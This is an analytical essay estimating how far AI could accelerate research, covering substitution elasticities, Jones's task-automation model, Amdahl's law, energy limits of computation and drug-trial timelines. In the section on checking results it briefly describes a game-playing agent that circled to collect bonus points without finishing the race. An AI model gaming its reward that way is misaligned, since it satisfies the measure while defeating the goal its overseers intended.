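Evidence from research itself is scarcer. Benjamin Jones relies mainly on a 2019 study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which estimated σ from how output changed with the inputs. It found σ below 1 in every field and about 1/2 in the typical one. The study compared teams that differed in their people, not their machines, so it applies to AI only by analogy. The same caution applies to σ between computing power and researchers, which affects how far AI can speed up AI research.

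Jones also points out that inverting a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand now takes a computer a minute, yet economics has not progressed at anything like that rate. He takes this as a strong sign that σ is low. The argument only works if the task was a large part of research before computers took it over. Suppose matrix arithmetic took 2% of an economist's budget and became a million times more productive. Even at σ = 1, where output has no cap, research would speed up by only about 32%. With a share of one-third, it would speed up a hundredfold, and the absence of such a jump would be much stronger evidence that σ is low.

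Jones's comparison with Amdahl's law, a rule about the speed of computer programs, is also less exact than it appears. Under this law, a program that spends a third of its time on one step runs 1.5 times as fast if that step becomes instant. Jones treats this as a case of σ = 1/2, which is correct if the inputs are the speeds of the steps. But the processor also uses the time saved for the remaining steps, just as a laboratory can move its spare money to experiments. If we treat time as a budget, the law corresponds to σ = 0, for which the formula that allows spending to move also gives 1.5.

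Spending on computers gives a more useful test. When an input becomes abundant, its share of total income falls if σ is below 1 and rises if σ is above 1. In the earlier table, if each unit of an input earns what the last unit adds to output, a hundredfold increase in intelligence cuts its share from 50% to 1% at σ = 1/2 and raises it to 91% at σ = 2. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of American business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, despite an enormous increase in computing power. This fall is stronger evidence that σ is below 1 because new uses for computers should have pushed the share up, but it doesn't show whether σ is, for example, 0.3 or 0.8.

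### What an error in σ does to the result

The next table applies the formulas to a group of tasks with a cost share of one-third. Each entry is the factor by which output rises.

| σ | Tasks 100 times as productive, other inputs in place | Tasks infinitely productive, other inputs in place | Tasks infinitely productive, spending moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.78 |
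| 0.5 | 1.49 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 0.6 | 1.77 | 1.84 | 2.76 |
| 0.75 | 2.48 | 3.38 | 5.06 |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 38 | 58 |
| 1 | 4.6 | no cap | no cap |

An error in σ matters little when σ is low but a great deal when it is near 1. With other inputs held fixed, increasing σ from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the cap from 1.19 to 1.84, and increasing it to 0.9 raises the cap to 38. Gechert and colleagues found an average of 0.9 before their corrections, and their preferred figure is 0.3. A forecaster who used the uncorrected average would report a cap about 32 times as high as one who used the preferred figure.

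The difference is much smaller for a large but finite improvement. If the tasks become 100 times as productive, output rises by a factor of 1.19 at σ = 0.3 and 3.6 at σ = 0.9. For a ten-year forecast, it therefore makes more sense to put a specific improvement into the CES function than to quote the cap.

Forecasters who are unsure about σ should also calculate the result for several values instead of using their average. If 0.3 and 0.9 are equally likely, the cap is either 1.19 or 38, and the average of the two caps is nearly 20. Using the average σ of 0.6 gives a cap of only 1.84. On present evidence, 0.3 to 0.6 is a sensible range for a field that keeps its current methods. Values closer to 1 are worth trying for longer periods, because researchers have time to develop methods that need less of the scarce inputs.

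## Measuring the share of research tasks AI can do

In the examples so far, the tasks that improved took up a fixed third of a laboratory's budget. AI can also take over work that researchers do now, which increases the share of the budget it affects and raises the cap. Benjamin Jones's 2025 model of research covers both machines getting better at the tasks they already do and machines taking on new ones.

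### A project as a list of tasks

Jones treats a research project as a long list of tasks, such as choosing a question, writing code, running an assay and drafting the paper. Either people or machines do each task, and "machines" include centrifuges and telescopes as well as AI. The research team divides a fixed budget among the tasks to progress as fast as possible. The goal can be as narrow as finding the shape of one protein or as broad as lengthening human life.

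The effect of AI then depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how much more they get done per dollar than people would, and the strength of bottlenecks between tasks. Jones expresses bottleneck strength as θ, where σ = 1/(1 − θ). His main case is θ = −1, which gives σ = 1/2, and his case of milder bottlenecks is θ = −1/2, which gives σ = 2/3.

Jones starts from American and OECD figures in which about two-thirds of research spending goes to pay and a third to machines and other non-labor inputs. In his worked examples, machines already do half of the tasks. At σ = 1/2, these two figures imply that machines get about four times as much done per dollar as people would at the same tasks. His results give the speed of progress per dollar, so a bigger research budget would speed up progress further.

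### Better machines at the same tasks

If machines become 1% more productive at the tasks they already do, progress speeds up by 1% times the machines' share of spending, or about 0.33%. Applying this rule doesn't require knowing σ, because a laboratory's accounts show the share.

The rule overstates the effect of large improvements. If it held for a hundredfold improvement in the machines' ability, progress would be 100^(1/3), or 4.6, times as fast. Jones's formula, with σ = 1/2, gives only 2.04. As machine work becomes cheaper, the team moves money to the tasks that still hold it back, and the machines' share of spending falls from 33% to about 5%. Another 1% improvement then speeds up progress by only about 0.05%. With unlimited ability, progress would be 2.25 times as fast, the cap found earlier for a laboratory that can move its spending.

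Even the cap of 2.25 is too high, because the non-labor third of the budget also pays for buildings, chemicals and microscopes. If AI does half of the non-labor tasks and the rest stay the same, the cap falls to 1.44.

### Taking over human tasks

Much larger gains are possible when AI also does work that people do now. Suppose it takes over half of the human tasks, so that the automation share is 50%, and that machines become unlimitedly good at everything they do. The cap at σ = 1/2 follows in three steps:

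1. Human tasks used to take two-thirds of the budget. People keep half of those tasks, which used to take one-third.
2. All the other tasks are now free, so the cost share s of the free tasks is two-thirds.
3. Progress rises by a factor of (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ)), which is (1/3)^(−2), or 9.

The table repeats the calculation for other automation shares and other values of σ.

| Share of human tasks AI takes over | Cap at σ = 0.3 | Cap at σ = 1/2 | Cap at σ = 2/3 |
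|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.8 | 2.25 | 3.4 |
| 25% | 2.7 | 4 | 8 |
| 50% | 4.8 | 9 | 27 |
| 90% | 48 | 225 | 3,375 |
| Share needed for a tenfold cap | 70% | 53% | 30% |

Jones is particularly interested in a tenfold speed-up. Some writers define "transformative AI" as AI that changes history as much as the industrial revolution did, when growth rose to between 10 and 20 times its earlier rate. At σ = 1/2, no amount of intelligence gives a tenfold speed-up until AI has taken over about 53% of human research tasks. Beyond that, the ability required falls quickly as AI takes over more tasks. Machines must become roughly 100 times as productive if AI takes over 60% of human tasks, but only about 10 times as productive if it takes over 80%.

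Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. This holds below the threshold, but ability becomes important again at high automation shares. If machines become 100 times as productive, progress speeds up by a factor of 6.8 at an automation share of 50%, which is most of the maximum possible factor of 9. At 90%, it speeds up by a factor of 59, far below the maximum possible 225. If AI took over every human task with only the fourfold cost advantage that machines have in Jones's starting point, progress would speed up by a factor of only 2.25.

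Jones applies the threshold to Amodei's millions of geniuses, writing that powerful AI would not bring a tenfold speed-up at σ = 1/2 if more than half of human research tasks can't be done on a computer. Amodei's definition lets the AI direct robots and laboratory equipment, so whether it reaches the threshold depends partly on who carries out the physical steps. When an AI designs an experiment and a technician performs it, the technician's work is still a human task that holds back progress.

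The automation share is also easy to measure wrongly. Jones assumes that people are equally productive at every task, so half of the human tasks cost half of the payroll. In a real laboratory, AI might take over five of ten tasks, but those five might have used only a fifth of the researchers' paid time. The cap at σ = 1/2 would then be about 3.5, whereas counting tasks would give 9. It is therefore better to weight each task by its cost.

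Automation can also create new work for people. Bronwyn Hall (2025), an economist who wrote a comment on the model, discussed particle physics, where computers radically improved some central tasks. According to Jones, she pointed out that people still do a high share of the important work there, and that new tools can create new human tasks. For example, someone may have to check what the machines produce. If AI takes over half of the human tasks but creates necessary new work equal to a fifth of the original amount, human work falls by only 30% and the cap is 4.6. For this reason, Jones expects AI that can check its own results to be critical.

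### The microscopes and the mice

A cap of 225 assumes that everything in the non-labor third of the budget, including microscopes, chemicals and mice, becomes infinitely productive, which requires more than very good AI. Jones acknowledges that the largest multiples are harder to reach if AI does only some of the machine tasks, and he gives formulas for how much harder.

| Share of human tasks AI takes over | All non-labor inputs become unlimited | Half of them do | None of them do |
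|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 4 | 2.25 |
| 90% | 225 | 18 | 6.3 |
| 100% | no cap | 36 | 9 |

All the entries use σ = 1/2. In the last column, AI cannot produce a tenfold speed-up even after it has taken over every human task, because a third of the original budget still goes to inputs that are no better than before. A forecaster who expects AI to speed up a laboratory science tenfold therefore needs to explain how equipment and materials will also improve, or assume a larger budget or a higher σ. Amodei's guess of at least ten times today's rate of discovery in biology needs such an explanation, and he tries to provide one with his idea of routing around limits.

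In pure mathematics or software, nearly all the spending is on thinking, so the part of the budget that AI doesn't affect is small and the cap on its gains can be enormous. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) said he expects the biggest effects in work already done entirely on a computer.

### Evidence on the strength of bottlenecks

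The tenfold threshold in the first table ranges from 30% to 70%, depending on σ. Jones bases his preferred value of σ, 1/2, on a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They gave each author of a scientific paper or patent a citation index that accounted for coauthors, then examined how team members' indices combined to predict the impact of the team's work.

In most fields the best predictor was close to the harmonic mean, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Watch out for the weakies!* (2019). The harmonic mean corresponds to σ = 1/2 and gives low values more influence than an ordinary average does. If two coauthors have indices of 10 and 90, their ordinary average is 50 but their harmonic mean is 18. The harmonic mean would stay below 20 however high the stronger coauthor's index rose, but raising the weaker coauthor's index from 10 to 20 would lift it to about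 33.

This is good evidence that a weak coauthor holds a team back, but much less direct evidence about AI. A coauthor usually does many tasks, so σ between coauthors may differ from σ between tasks. The study also found that people tend to work with others of similar citation impact, so the data include fewer very unequal teams. An AI that is a thousand times as productive as a person at one task and useless at another is far more uneven than these teams.

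Some fields do have data on machines. In *Economic Impacts of AI Augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2023) measured researchers' skills and computing resources in two established uses of deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. They found support for the idea that deep learning makes research output more responsive to capital. In Jones's model, output becomes more responsive to capital when machines take over more tasks, but if σ is below 1, it becomes less responsive when machines get better at the tasks they already do. The result therefore fits a rising automation share, but it doesn't supply the missing value of σ.

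Jones also offers two rough tests for fields without such data. One is to ask whether a single mistake can ruin a project. The economist Michael Kremer modeled this kind of production in 1993. His O-ring model is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model's simplest form, a project succeeds only if every step succeeds. A project with 50 independent steps, each done correctly 98% of the time, succeeds 36% of the time.

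The mistake test can only show that σ is at most 1. If total failure at one task makes the whole project worthless, σ could still be 0.3, 0.9 or exactly 1, and at exactly 1 output has no cap. A rocket with no engine won't fly, but we can infer little from this about how much faster engineers could develop rockets with much better software.

Jones's other test is to look for past cases in which researchers became vastly better at one important task and ask whether the whole field sped up. In his 2026 talk, he gave the examples of telescopes and microscopes, which are central to their fields. He argued that astronomers still struggle with dark matter and biologists still can't cure many diseases.

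Unsolved problems are poor evidence about the speed of progress, however, because progress can reveal new ones. Astronomers needed telescopes to discover the problem of dark matter. A telescope also does something nobody could do by eye, while Jones's model assumes that people can do every task. His example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, fits the model better. Biologists could already work out these shapes slowly in the laboratory, and a drug developer who knows a shape must still complete many experimental steps.

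Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, present a rival model that allows larger gains from intelligence than Jones's does. They divide research into generating questions, generating ideas, designing what to test, and testing, and multiply the productivities of the four stages. A stage with zero productivity stops research, as in Jones's model, but doubling the productivity of any one stage doubles the productivity of research as a whole.

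The multiplication makes sense when thinking improves the yield of a scarce experiment. Suppose one in 20 of the compounds a laboratory tests works. An AI that picked only working compounds would give the laboratory 20 times as many successes from the same number of tests. Jones's model would leave out much of this gain if choosing compounds and testing them were separate tasks with σ = 1/2. The gain is limited because at most 100% of the compounds can work, and it is smaller in fields where most experiments already succeed. To choose between the two models, a forecaster needs to know how often experiments in the field fail because researchers chose the wrong thing to test.

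Agrawal and colleagues don't predict an explosion, though. They assume, rather than show, that some stages will still need human judgment for about ten years, especially where data are sparse. This assumption about AI's abilities keeps the slowest human stage important in their model.

### A burst and a lasting gain

All these multiples describe the speed of progress just after AI improves. How fast progress is after that depends on whether each advance makes the next one harder. Charles Jones (2025) describes economic growth as research effort multiplied by research productivity. Effort has been rising and productivity falling, so the economy needs ever more research effort to keep growing at about 2% a year.

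This is what economists mean when they say ideas are getting harder to find. Benjamin Jones cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, as evidence that this is happening both in the whole economy and in computer chips. In Jones's model, φ measures how past progress affects new progress. For an outcome that grows by a percentage each year, a one-time improvement in AI raises the growth rate permanently only if φ is at least 1, and the evidence indicates that φ is below 1.

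Suppose productivity grows by 2% a year because research effort is rising just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty. Suppose also, for illustration, that φ = −1, so each time productivity doubles, the same amount of research produces only a quarter as much growth. If AI then makes research ten times as effective permanently, growth jumps to 20% a year. After ten years, productivity is about twice what it would have been without AI, but growth has fallen to 5%. Growth eventually returns to 2%, with productivity about 3.2 times what it would have been without AI.

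So a tenfold burst can leave a lasting gain of only about threefold. If AI keeps improving, each improvement adds a new burst, and progress can stay fast for longer. But these improvements can raise the speed of research only up to a cap, and growth fades in the same way once research nears it. A forecaster should say whether a multiple applies to the first year or to the average over ten years, because the two can differ widely.

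Even a small multiple of the growth rate can be important if it lasts. Jones considers a rise in annual productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6%, the same factor of 1.44 as in the case where AI does half of the non-labor tasks. Over 150 years, 2.6% growth would multiply living standards by about 47, compared with about 15 at 1.8%. Jones calls AI with effects of this size "economically meaningful". But his model implies that a single burst wouldn't sustain such growth, so the comparison holds only if AI keeps improving or research spending rises faster than before. Agrawal and colleagues would call a doubling of growth from 2% to 4% a transformation, which is a lower bar than a tenfold increase.

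### Getting the numbers from benchmarks

Most fields have no reliable estimate of the share of research tasks AI can do, but Jones thinks AI benchmarks could provide one. His example is PaperBench, a 2025 test in which AI models try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers. Its designers divided the work into 8,316 separately gradable tasks and compared AI's success and speed with people's.

Someone could use such a test to fill in the model as follows:

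1. Choose the outcome, such as a successful replication, and list the tasks it requires.
2. Mark the tasks that AI does both reliably and more cheaply than people, which gives the share AI can take over.
3. Measure AI's advantage per dollar at each of those tasks.
4. Estimate σ by experiment, giving some teams more resources for one task and other teams more for another, and comparing the results.

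The fourth step would address the main weakness of the 2019 study, because the experimenters could vary the machines directly. It would also show how to average the scores. Most benchmarks report the percentage of correct answers, so success on one task can make up for failure on another. This is right for an exam, but Jones points out that in a real project the 2% an AI got wrong may ruin the work.

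In PaperBench, the best AI model replicated 21% of the 8,316 tasks. If AI took over 21% of human research tasks and machines became infinitely good at them, the cap at σ = 1/2 would be 3.6. But the 21% describes models from 2025, which makes it far too old to use as a current estimate. It also covers only replication, where someone else has already chosen the question and found a method that works. The tasks also differ in cost, so a forecaster would need to weight them by cost before using the result.

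Benchmarks can also miss gains when AI helps people with a task without taking it over. Agrawal and colleagues note that benchmark designers tend to favor tasks that AI can do alone, perhaps because tests of AI as an assistant are harder to design. Jones's model also leaves out these gains, since it assigns each task entirely to a person or entirely to a machine and keeps people's productivity fixed. If AI doubled researchers' hourly output on each of their tasks, his formula would give 54% faster progress at σ = 1/2, even though the automation share would still be zero.

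## Sorting the five limits by how they act

A production function handles inputs that come in amounts, such as ovens. Several limits on Amodei's list don't come in amounts, so it helps to sort the list by where each limit belongs in an estimate.

| Kind of limit | Items on Amodei's list | Where it enters the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Data, and the equipment that collects them | As a quantity in the production function |
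| Delay | Speed of the outside world | As time on the calendar |
| Ceiling | Physical laws, intrinsic complexity | As a maximum on the result |
| Rule | Constraints from humans | As a restriction on what a team may try |

Suppose a laboratory needs six years of research and four years of aging test cells to develop a better battery. According to the production function, AI makes the research three times as fast with the equipment the laboratory can afford, which cuts six years to two. The aging test still takes four years, so the project takes six years instead of ten. If the chemistry allows at most 50% more energy per kilogram than the old battery stores, better research can't raise that limit. And if the law bans a toxic ingredient, the researchers have to rule out every design that uses it from the start.

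A forecaster who treats all four kinds as one scarce factor can get absurd results. Suppose the forecaster gives the waiting time a share of 40% and uses the formula for a laboratory that can move its spending. At σ = 1/2, infinitely productive research then speeds up the project by a factor of 0.4^(−2), or 6.25, and the battery is ready in 1.6 years, even though the aging test alone takes four years. The formula assumes that the laboratory can spend its savings on whatever is scarce, but it cannot buy a shorter test.

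Ceilings and rules cause different errors. More money doesn't raise a ceiling. Banning the only workable chemistry ends the project, while banning one of twenty equally good ones has almost no effect. A legislature can lift either ban with a vote.

### Overlaps

Amodei calls physical laws "a starker version" of the limit on the outside world's speed. This fits the speed of light, which sets a minimum delay for any signal, but not the minimum energy for erasing a bit, which is a limit on energy rather than time. Even the speed of light differs from the delays in biology, because a biologist can sometimes replace mice with an organism that grows faster, while no engineer can send a signal faster than light.

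He also writes that data, speed and complexity are related in biology. Slow experiments produce few results, and the many interacting reactions in a cell make those results hard to interpret. A forecaster could therefore count the same limit twice. Suppose data are scarce only because experiments are slow. A forecaster who halves the expected speed-up for slow experiments, then halves it again for scarce data, reduces it to a quarter when it should be a half.

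One way to check whether two limits are distinct is to imagine removing one and see whether the other remains. If mouse experiments took a minute, biologists would have far more data, so slow experiments and scarce data are largely the same limit in that field. Particle collisions are already almost instantaneous, yet physicists still lack data because they need a bigger accelerator, so the two limits are separate in particle physics.

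A clinical trial involves several kinds of limit, so it is better to classify its parts separately. The patients are an input, the months before a drug shows its effect are a delay, and the requirement for approval is a rule.

### Compute, energy and the ability to check results

Capital, energy and computing power aren't separate items on Amodei's list. His definition of powerful AI assumes enough computers to run millions of copies, which rules out a shortage of computers. An estimate for a particular year has to include this limit. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that tracks the industry, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, a hundredfold increase in quarterly sales takes about five years.

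It is harder to tell whether chips or electricity are scarcer. Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026) argue in *Photons = Tokens* that chips were the tighter limit in 2024. They estimate that the electricity AI used in the United States could have produced 44,500 tokens (pieces of text three or four characters long) a day for each person in the world, but people used only about 125 each.

This comparison doesn't support their conclusion, because the electricity figure is what AI actually consumed. At their own figure for energy per token, 125 tokens per person would use less than 0.3% of that electricity, so at least one of the estimates must be very wrong. Their conclusion may still be right, because AI used only about 1.6% of American electricity and could probably have bought more.

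The supply of some inputs is nearly fixed for a decade, but a buyer who pays enough can still get them. Chicago Booth's *How Many Questions Can the World Afford to Ask AI?* reports that a copper mine takes 15 to 20 years to open. It also cites a forecast that data centers will need 1.1 million metric tons of copper a year by 2030, about 4% of the 28 million tons the world now uses. Data center builders could therefore get copper by outbidding other users long before new mines open.

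The ability to check results is a more serious omission. Amodei suggests that research on aging may most need reliable biological markers of age, which would let researchers test a treatment without waiting decades. He adds in a footnote that scientists might double the human lifespan within five to ten years and not yet know it. Checking can be an input, such as reviewers' hours, or a delay, such as the wait to see how long patients live.

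A bad measure is worse than a slow one. Chicago Booth describes an AI agent trained to get a high score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which drove in circles hitting bonus targets and never finished the race. Similarly, a more intelligent AI working from a poor marker of aging might improve the marker further without making patients any healthier.

### The minimum energy of computation

Physical laws are the firmest limits on Amodei's list, and one applies directly to AI. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases information. Ordinary arithmetic constantly erases information. For example, 2 + 2 and 1 + 3 both equal 4, so a computer that keeps only the answer has lost the original numbers.

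The minimum energy for erasing one bit is

E = k × T × ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, this is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

Present chips use far more energy than this minimum. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, estimates that one switching event in a conventional chip uses about a million times the minimum, and Litowitz and colleagues give a range from a thousand to a million times. They also report a gap of 5 × 10^19 for producing a token, but their minimum covers only the 12 bits they assign to the token. By their figures, a token takes about 10^12 arithmetic operations. If each operation erases ten bits, the minimum is about 3 × 10^−8 joules, and the 1.8 joules a token uses is about 60 million times as much.

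Conventional chips can't close all of this gap, because a transistor needs much more energy than Landauer's minimum to store a bit reliably, and each operation also has to charge the wires between transistors. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated the maximum efficiency of these chips by giving each quantity in the calculation a plausible range and computing the result for many random combinations. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule on four-bit numbers, about 200 times the efficiency of the H100, a leading AI chip at the time. The range within one standard deviation is about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

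Hardware newer than NVIDIA's H100 still has room to improve. The company's figures for a 100-megawatt data center built with its Vera Rubin systems work out to 1.4 × 10^13 four-bit operations per joule for training, or about 1/340 of the central estimate of the maximum. Those figures cover the whole site, so the chips themselves may be closer to the maximum.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's minimum applies only to erasing information, so a computer could in principle avoid it by never erasing anything. Landauer considered this but thought the stored records would soon fill the memory, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025). In 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett found that a computer could avoid this problem by running a calculation forward, copying the answer, and then running the calculation backward to return the rest of the memory to its blank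 state.

*Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (Bennett, 2011) explains that programmers can rewrite any deterministic computation in this reversible form if the machine keeps a copy of the input. On suitable hardware, the energy lost per step approaches zero as the machine slows down.

This is correct as physics, but a useful computer has limited memory and can't run arbitrarily slowly. Thumann and Soloveichik (2026), in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, calculated the schedule that uses the least energy for a long chain of steps under these limits. Suppose the machine can store four intermediate results, and erasing one uses eight times as much energy as a reversible operation. The best schedule then advances four steps at a time, using nine reversible operations and one erasure. If a reversible operation uses one unit of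 energy, this takes 17 units, or 4.25 per step. Erasing every old result would take 9 per step, so the machine saves about half the energy but performs more than twice as many computing operations. If an erasure uses less energy than a reversible operation, erasing every old result uses the least energy.

Reversible designs can save energy long before chips approach Landauer's minimum. Thornton describes circuits that return electric charge to the power supply instead of losing its energy as heat. This works only if the circuit can undo its last state, so erasing a bit wastes the energy of a full switching event. The circuits also trade speed for energy roughly one for one. Thornton expects them to suit highly repetitive calculations better than general-purpose processors.

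AI is a promising use for reversible computing, Quanta Magazine reports, because many chips can share the work. Two chips at half speed could do the work of one at full speed with about half the energy. But Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and its electricity at about $3,000 over five years. If a reversible chip had the same costs at full speed, adding a second one would cost $30,000 and save $1,500. Reversible computing therefore makes economic sense only if chips become much cheaper relative to electricity, or if a company can't get more power at any reasonable price. An early test chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*.

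### Physical ceilings over ten years

The energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. At that rate, it would rise about 29-fold in a decade, and conventional chips would need 16 or 17 years to improve 200- to 340-fold. If AI doubled the pace of chip design, that would take eight or nine years. The ceiling could therefore matter within a decade only if AI had already made chip design much faster.

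Even then, companies could build more chips. Landauer's principle limits computing per joule, but total computing also depends on how many joules are available. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note that its publisher calls rough, estimates that the power going to AI chips could grow about 300,000-fold with solar energy collected on Earth. That would require a 100-fold increase in AI's share of electricity and a 3,000-fold increase in the energy supply. Construction on that scale would probably take far longer than ten years, so the supply of chips and power is likely to limit AI well before Landauer's principle does.

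Other physical limits already constrain technology. Light takes about 19 milliseconds to travel from New York to London in a vacuum and about 28 in glass fiber, so no amount of intelligence could make a good fiber link between the two cities even twice as fast. Forecasters should therefore compare each technology with its own physical limit, since one may have room for a millionfold improvement and another almost none.

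### Could any result prove the framework wrong?

Critics can fairly object that no result would count against Amodei's framework, because a supporter can explain slow progress by a limit and fast progress by a way around that limit.

The objection applies to the framework but not to every estimate made with it. A CES function also fits a wide range of results when σ is unspecified, but the claim that σ is 1/2 in a particular field can be false. Amodei's list similarly organizes an estimate that still needs numbers.

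Amodei expects 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years and is very skeptical of getting 100 years in a single year. But he is also open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, which averages at least 100 years of progress a year. These statements are consistent only if a delay comes first and many parallel results follow, which is roughly how he describes it. A slow start would therefore not refute his forecast, nor would any total from 50 to 1,000 years of progress by the end of the ten years. A total well below 50 would count against it.

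The remedy is to name the limit, its size and a date beforehand. A bet between the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich, which Litowitz and colleagues recount, had most of these features. In 1980 Ehrlich and his colleagues chose a notional $200 worth of each of five metals that they expected to become scarcer, and Simon bet that the metals' inflation-adjusted prices would fall. By 1990 all five had fallen, and Ehrlich sent Simon a check for $576.07. The choice of date mattered, though, because Simon would have lost on four of the five metals if the bet had run until 2011, as the investor Jeremy Grantham later noted.

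A forecaster might predict that by 2030 AI will triple the number of promising designs at the battery laboratory, but that completed tests will rise by no more than 20% because the laboratory has too few test chambers. If so, the queue for the chambers should grow. If progress is slow while chambers are empty, the forecaster has named the wrong limit and can't save the prediction by blaming the law instead. A forecaster who expects the laboratory to work around the shortage should say which new test will replace the old one, when it will be ready and how much chamber time it will save.

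## Counting the waiting time that cannot be cut

The battery laboratory's aging test was easy to count because it happened once and took four years. Most research projects involve several rounds of thinking and waiting, so a forecaster has to add up the waits and decide which must happen in sequence.

### Amdahl's law as a rule for projects

We can count this waiting time with Amdahl's law, the rule about computer programs that Benjamin Jones compared with his model of research. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, an engineer at IBM, argued in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* that computers with many processors would be less useful than people hoped. About 40% of the instructions a computer carried out were housekeeping, such as moving data around, and apparently had to run in sequence. Amdahl thought engineers might halve this share but were very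 unlikely to cut it to a third of its size, so extra processors could make a program at most five to seven times as fast.

For a research project, the rule becomes

total time = (thinking time ÷ k) + waiting time,

where k is how many times faster the thinking gets. Suppose a project takes ten years, with four years of thought and three rounds of experiment lasting two years each. Each round depends on the results of the one before. The table gives the length of the project in years.

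| Speed of thought | Three rounds | Two rounds | One round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 10 times faster | 6.4 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| 100 times faster | 6.04 | 4.04 | 2.04 |
| Unlimited | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Making thought 100 times faster cuts the project to 6.04 years, so it finishes 1.7 times as fast as it originally would. If the researchers also need only one round instead of three, it takes 2.04 years and finishes 4.9 times as fast. Dropping two rounds at normal thinking speed saves about as much time as the hundredfold speed-up. But once thought is 100 times faster, even unlimited speed would save only another two weeks, while choosing experiments well enough to drop one round would save two years.

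Better thinking can remove rounds of testing. Suppose chemists know that exactly one of 1,000 ingredients causes a reaction, and they have ten test tubes. They could put 100 ingredients in each tube, divide the 100 from the tube that reacts into ten groups of ten, and then test the last ten one by one. That takes three rounds. A cleverer team numbers the ingredients in binary, which needs ten digits, and matches each tube to one digit. They put an ingredient in a tube only if its digit for that tube is 1. The tubes that react give the ingredient's number after one round. This method fails if two ingredients can each cause the reaction, because their patterns overlap.

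In a footnote, Amodei suggests that AI could learn more from a first round of experiments so that the second can focus on the key questions. He also thinks some minimum number of rounds will always be needed, because researchers can't deduce everything by logic.

People who doubt that AI will speed up science often use Amdahl's law without allowing for fewer rounds. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, supposes that reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project, so doing them 100 times faster saves less than 5% of the time. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that AI can address 30% of what holds back aviation and calculates a speed-up of at most 1.4 times. Their arithmetic is correct, but the results depend almost entirely on the shares they assumed.

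The law can also overstate the gain, because it treats a project as a single line of steps. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on chip design, calculates that a 20-fold speed-up in a step that takes 20% of the time makes the whole job 1.235 times as fast. It adds that the gain may be zero if the design would have been finished before a scheduled review anyway. Only thinking that holds up the next step counts as thinking time in the formula.

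### One project or many

A field can finish more projects each year without finishing any of them sooner. Suppose 100 ten-year projects are under way, with evenly spaced start dates, so ten finish each year. If AI lets the field run 1,000 at once, 100 will eventually finish each year, but the first of the extra projects won't finish for ten years.

Gustafson's law, a counterpart to Amdahl's law, describes how extra processors can do more work in the same time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to AI agents, which could handle more routine problems even where they can't solve a given problem faster.

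The drug industry is launching more new drugs each year, but it isn't bringing each one to approval faster. New drug launches worldwide rose from 54 in 2014 (Aitken, *Evolution of drug development*, 2024) to 79 in 2025 (IQVIA Institute, *Global R&D Trends 2026*, 2026). Roland's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025) found that the time from a drug's first human trial to its approval had broadly increased since 2015.

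Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* argues that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. This is a fair criticism for a single trial, since a better drug doesn't make patients enroll faster. But for a disease with no treatment, a higher chance of success can shorten the wait for one. If each candidate drug has a 10% chance of success and researchers test ten at once, the chance that at least one works is 65%, assuming the outcomes are independent. The other 35% of the time, patients have to wait for a second batch. If each candidate has a 50% chance, a second batch is almost never necessary.

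### The floor

However many people, machines or laboratories work on a project,

total time ≥ steps in the longest dependent chain × shortest possible step.

If the steps differ in length, the floor is the sum of their shortest possible times. Suppose a project needs 60 laboratory-years of experiments, and its longest chain of steps that must be done in order takes six years. Five laboratories would need at least 12 years, ten would need at least six, and a thousand would still need at least six.

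Amodei's assumptions about medicine fit this formula. He expects about one year per drug and "a few tries", so three tries in sequence would take at least three years. If each try took the roughly ten years that human trials and review take now, three tries would take about thirty years. Whether his forecast is possible therefore depends on how much of those ten years biology requires.

### Where a drug's years go

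A new drug first goes through discovery and animal studies. Phase I trials then test its safety in a small group of people, phase II trials look for signs that it works and for the right dose, and phase III trials compare it with existing treatment or a placebo in a large group. Finally, a regulator reviews the results.

| Stage | Years | Thought | Biological waiting | Recruitment and queueing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
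| Discovery and animal studies | 5.1 | Choosing a target, designing the molecule | Growing cells, watching animals for harm | Raising money, booking laboratories |
| Phase I | 2.3 | Choosing doses | Watching for side effects | Finding volunteers, preparing phase II |
| Phase II | 3.6 | Designing the trial, reading the results | Waiting for the drug to act | Finding patients, deciding on phase III |
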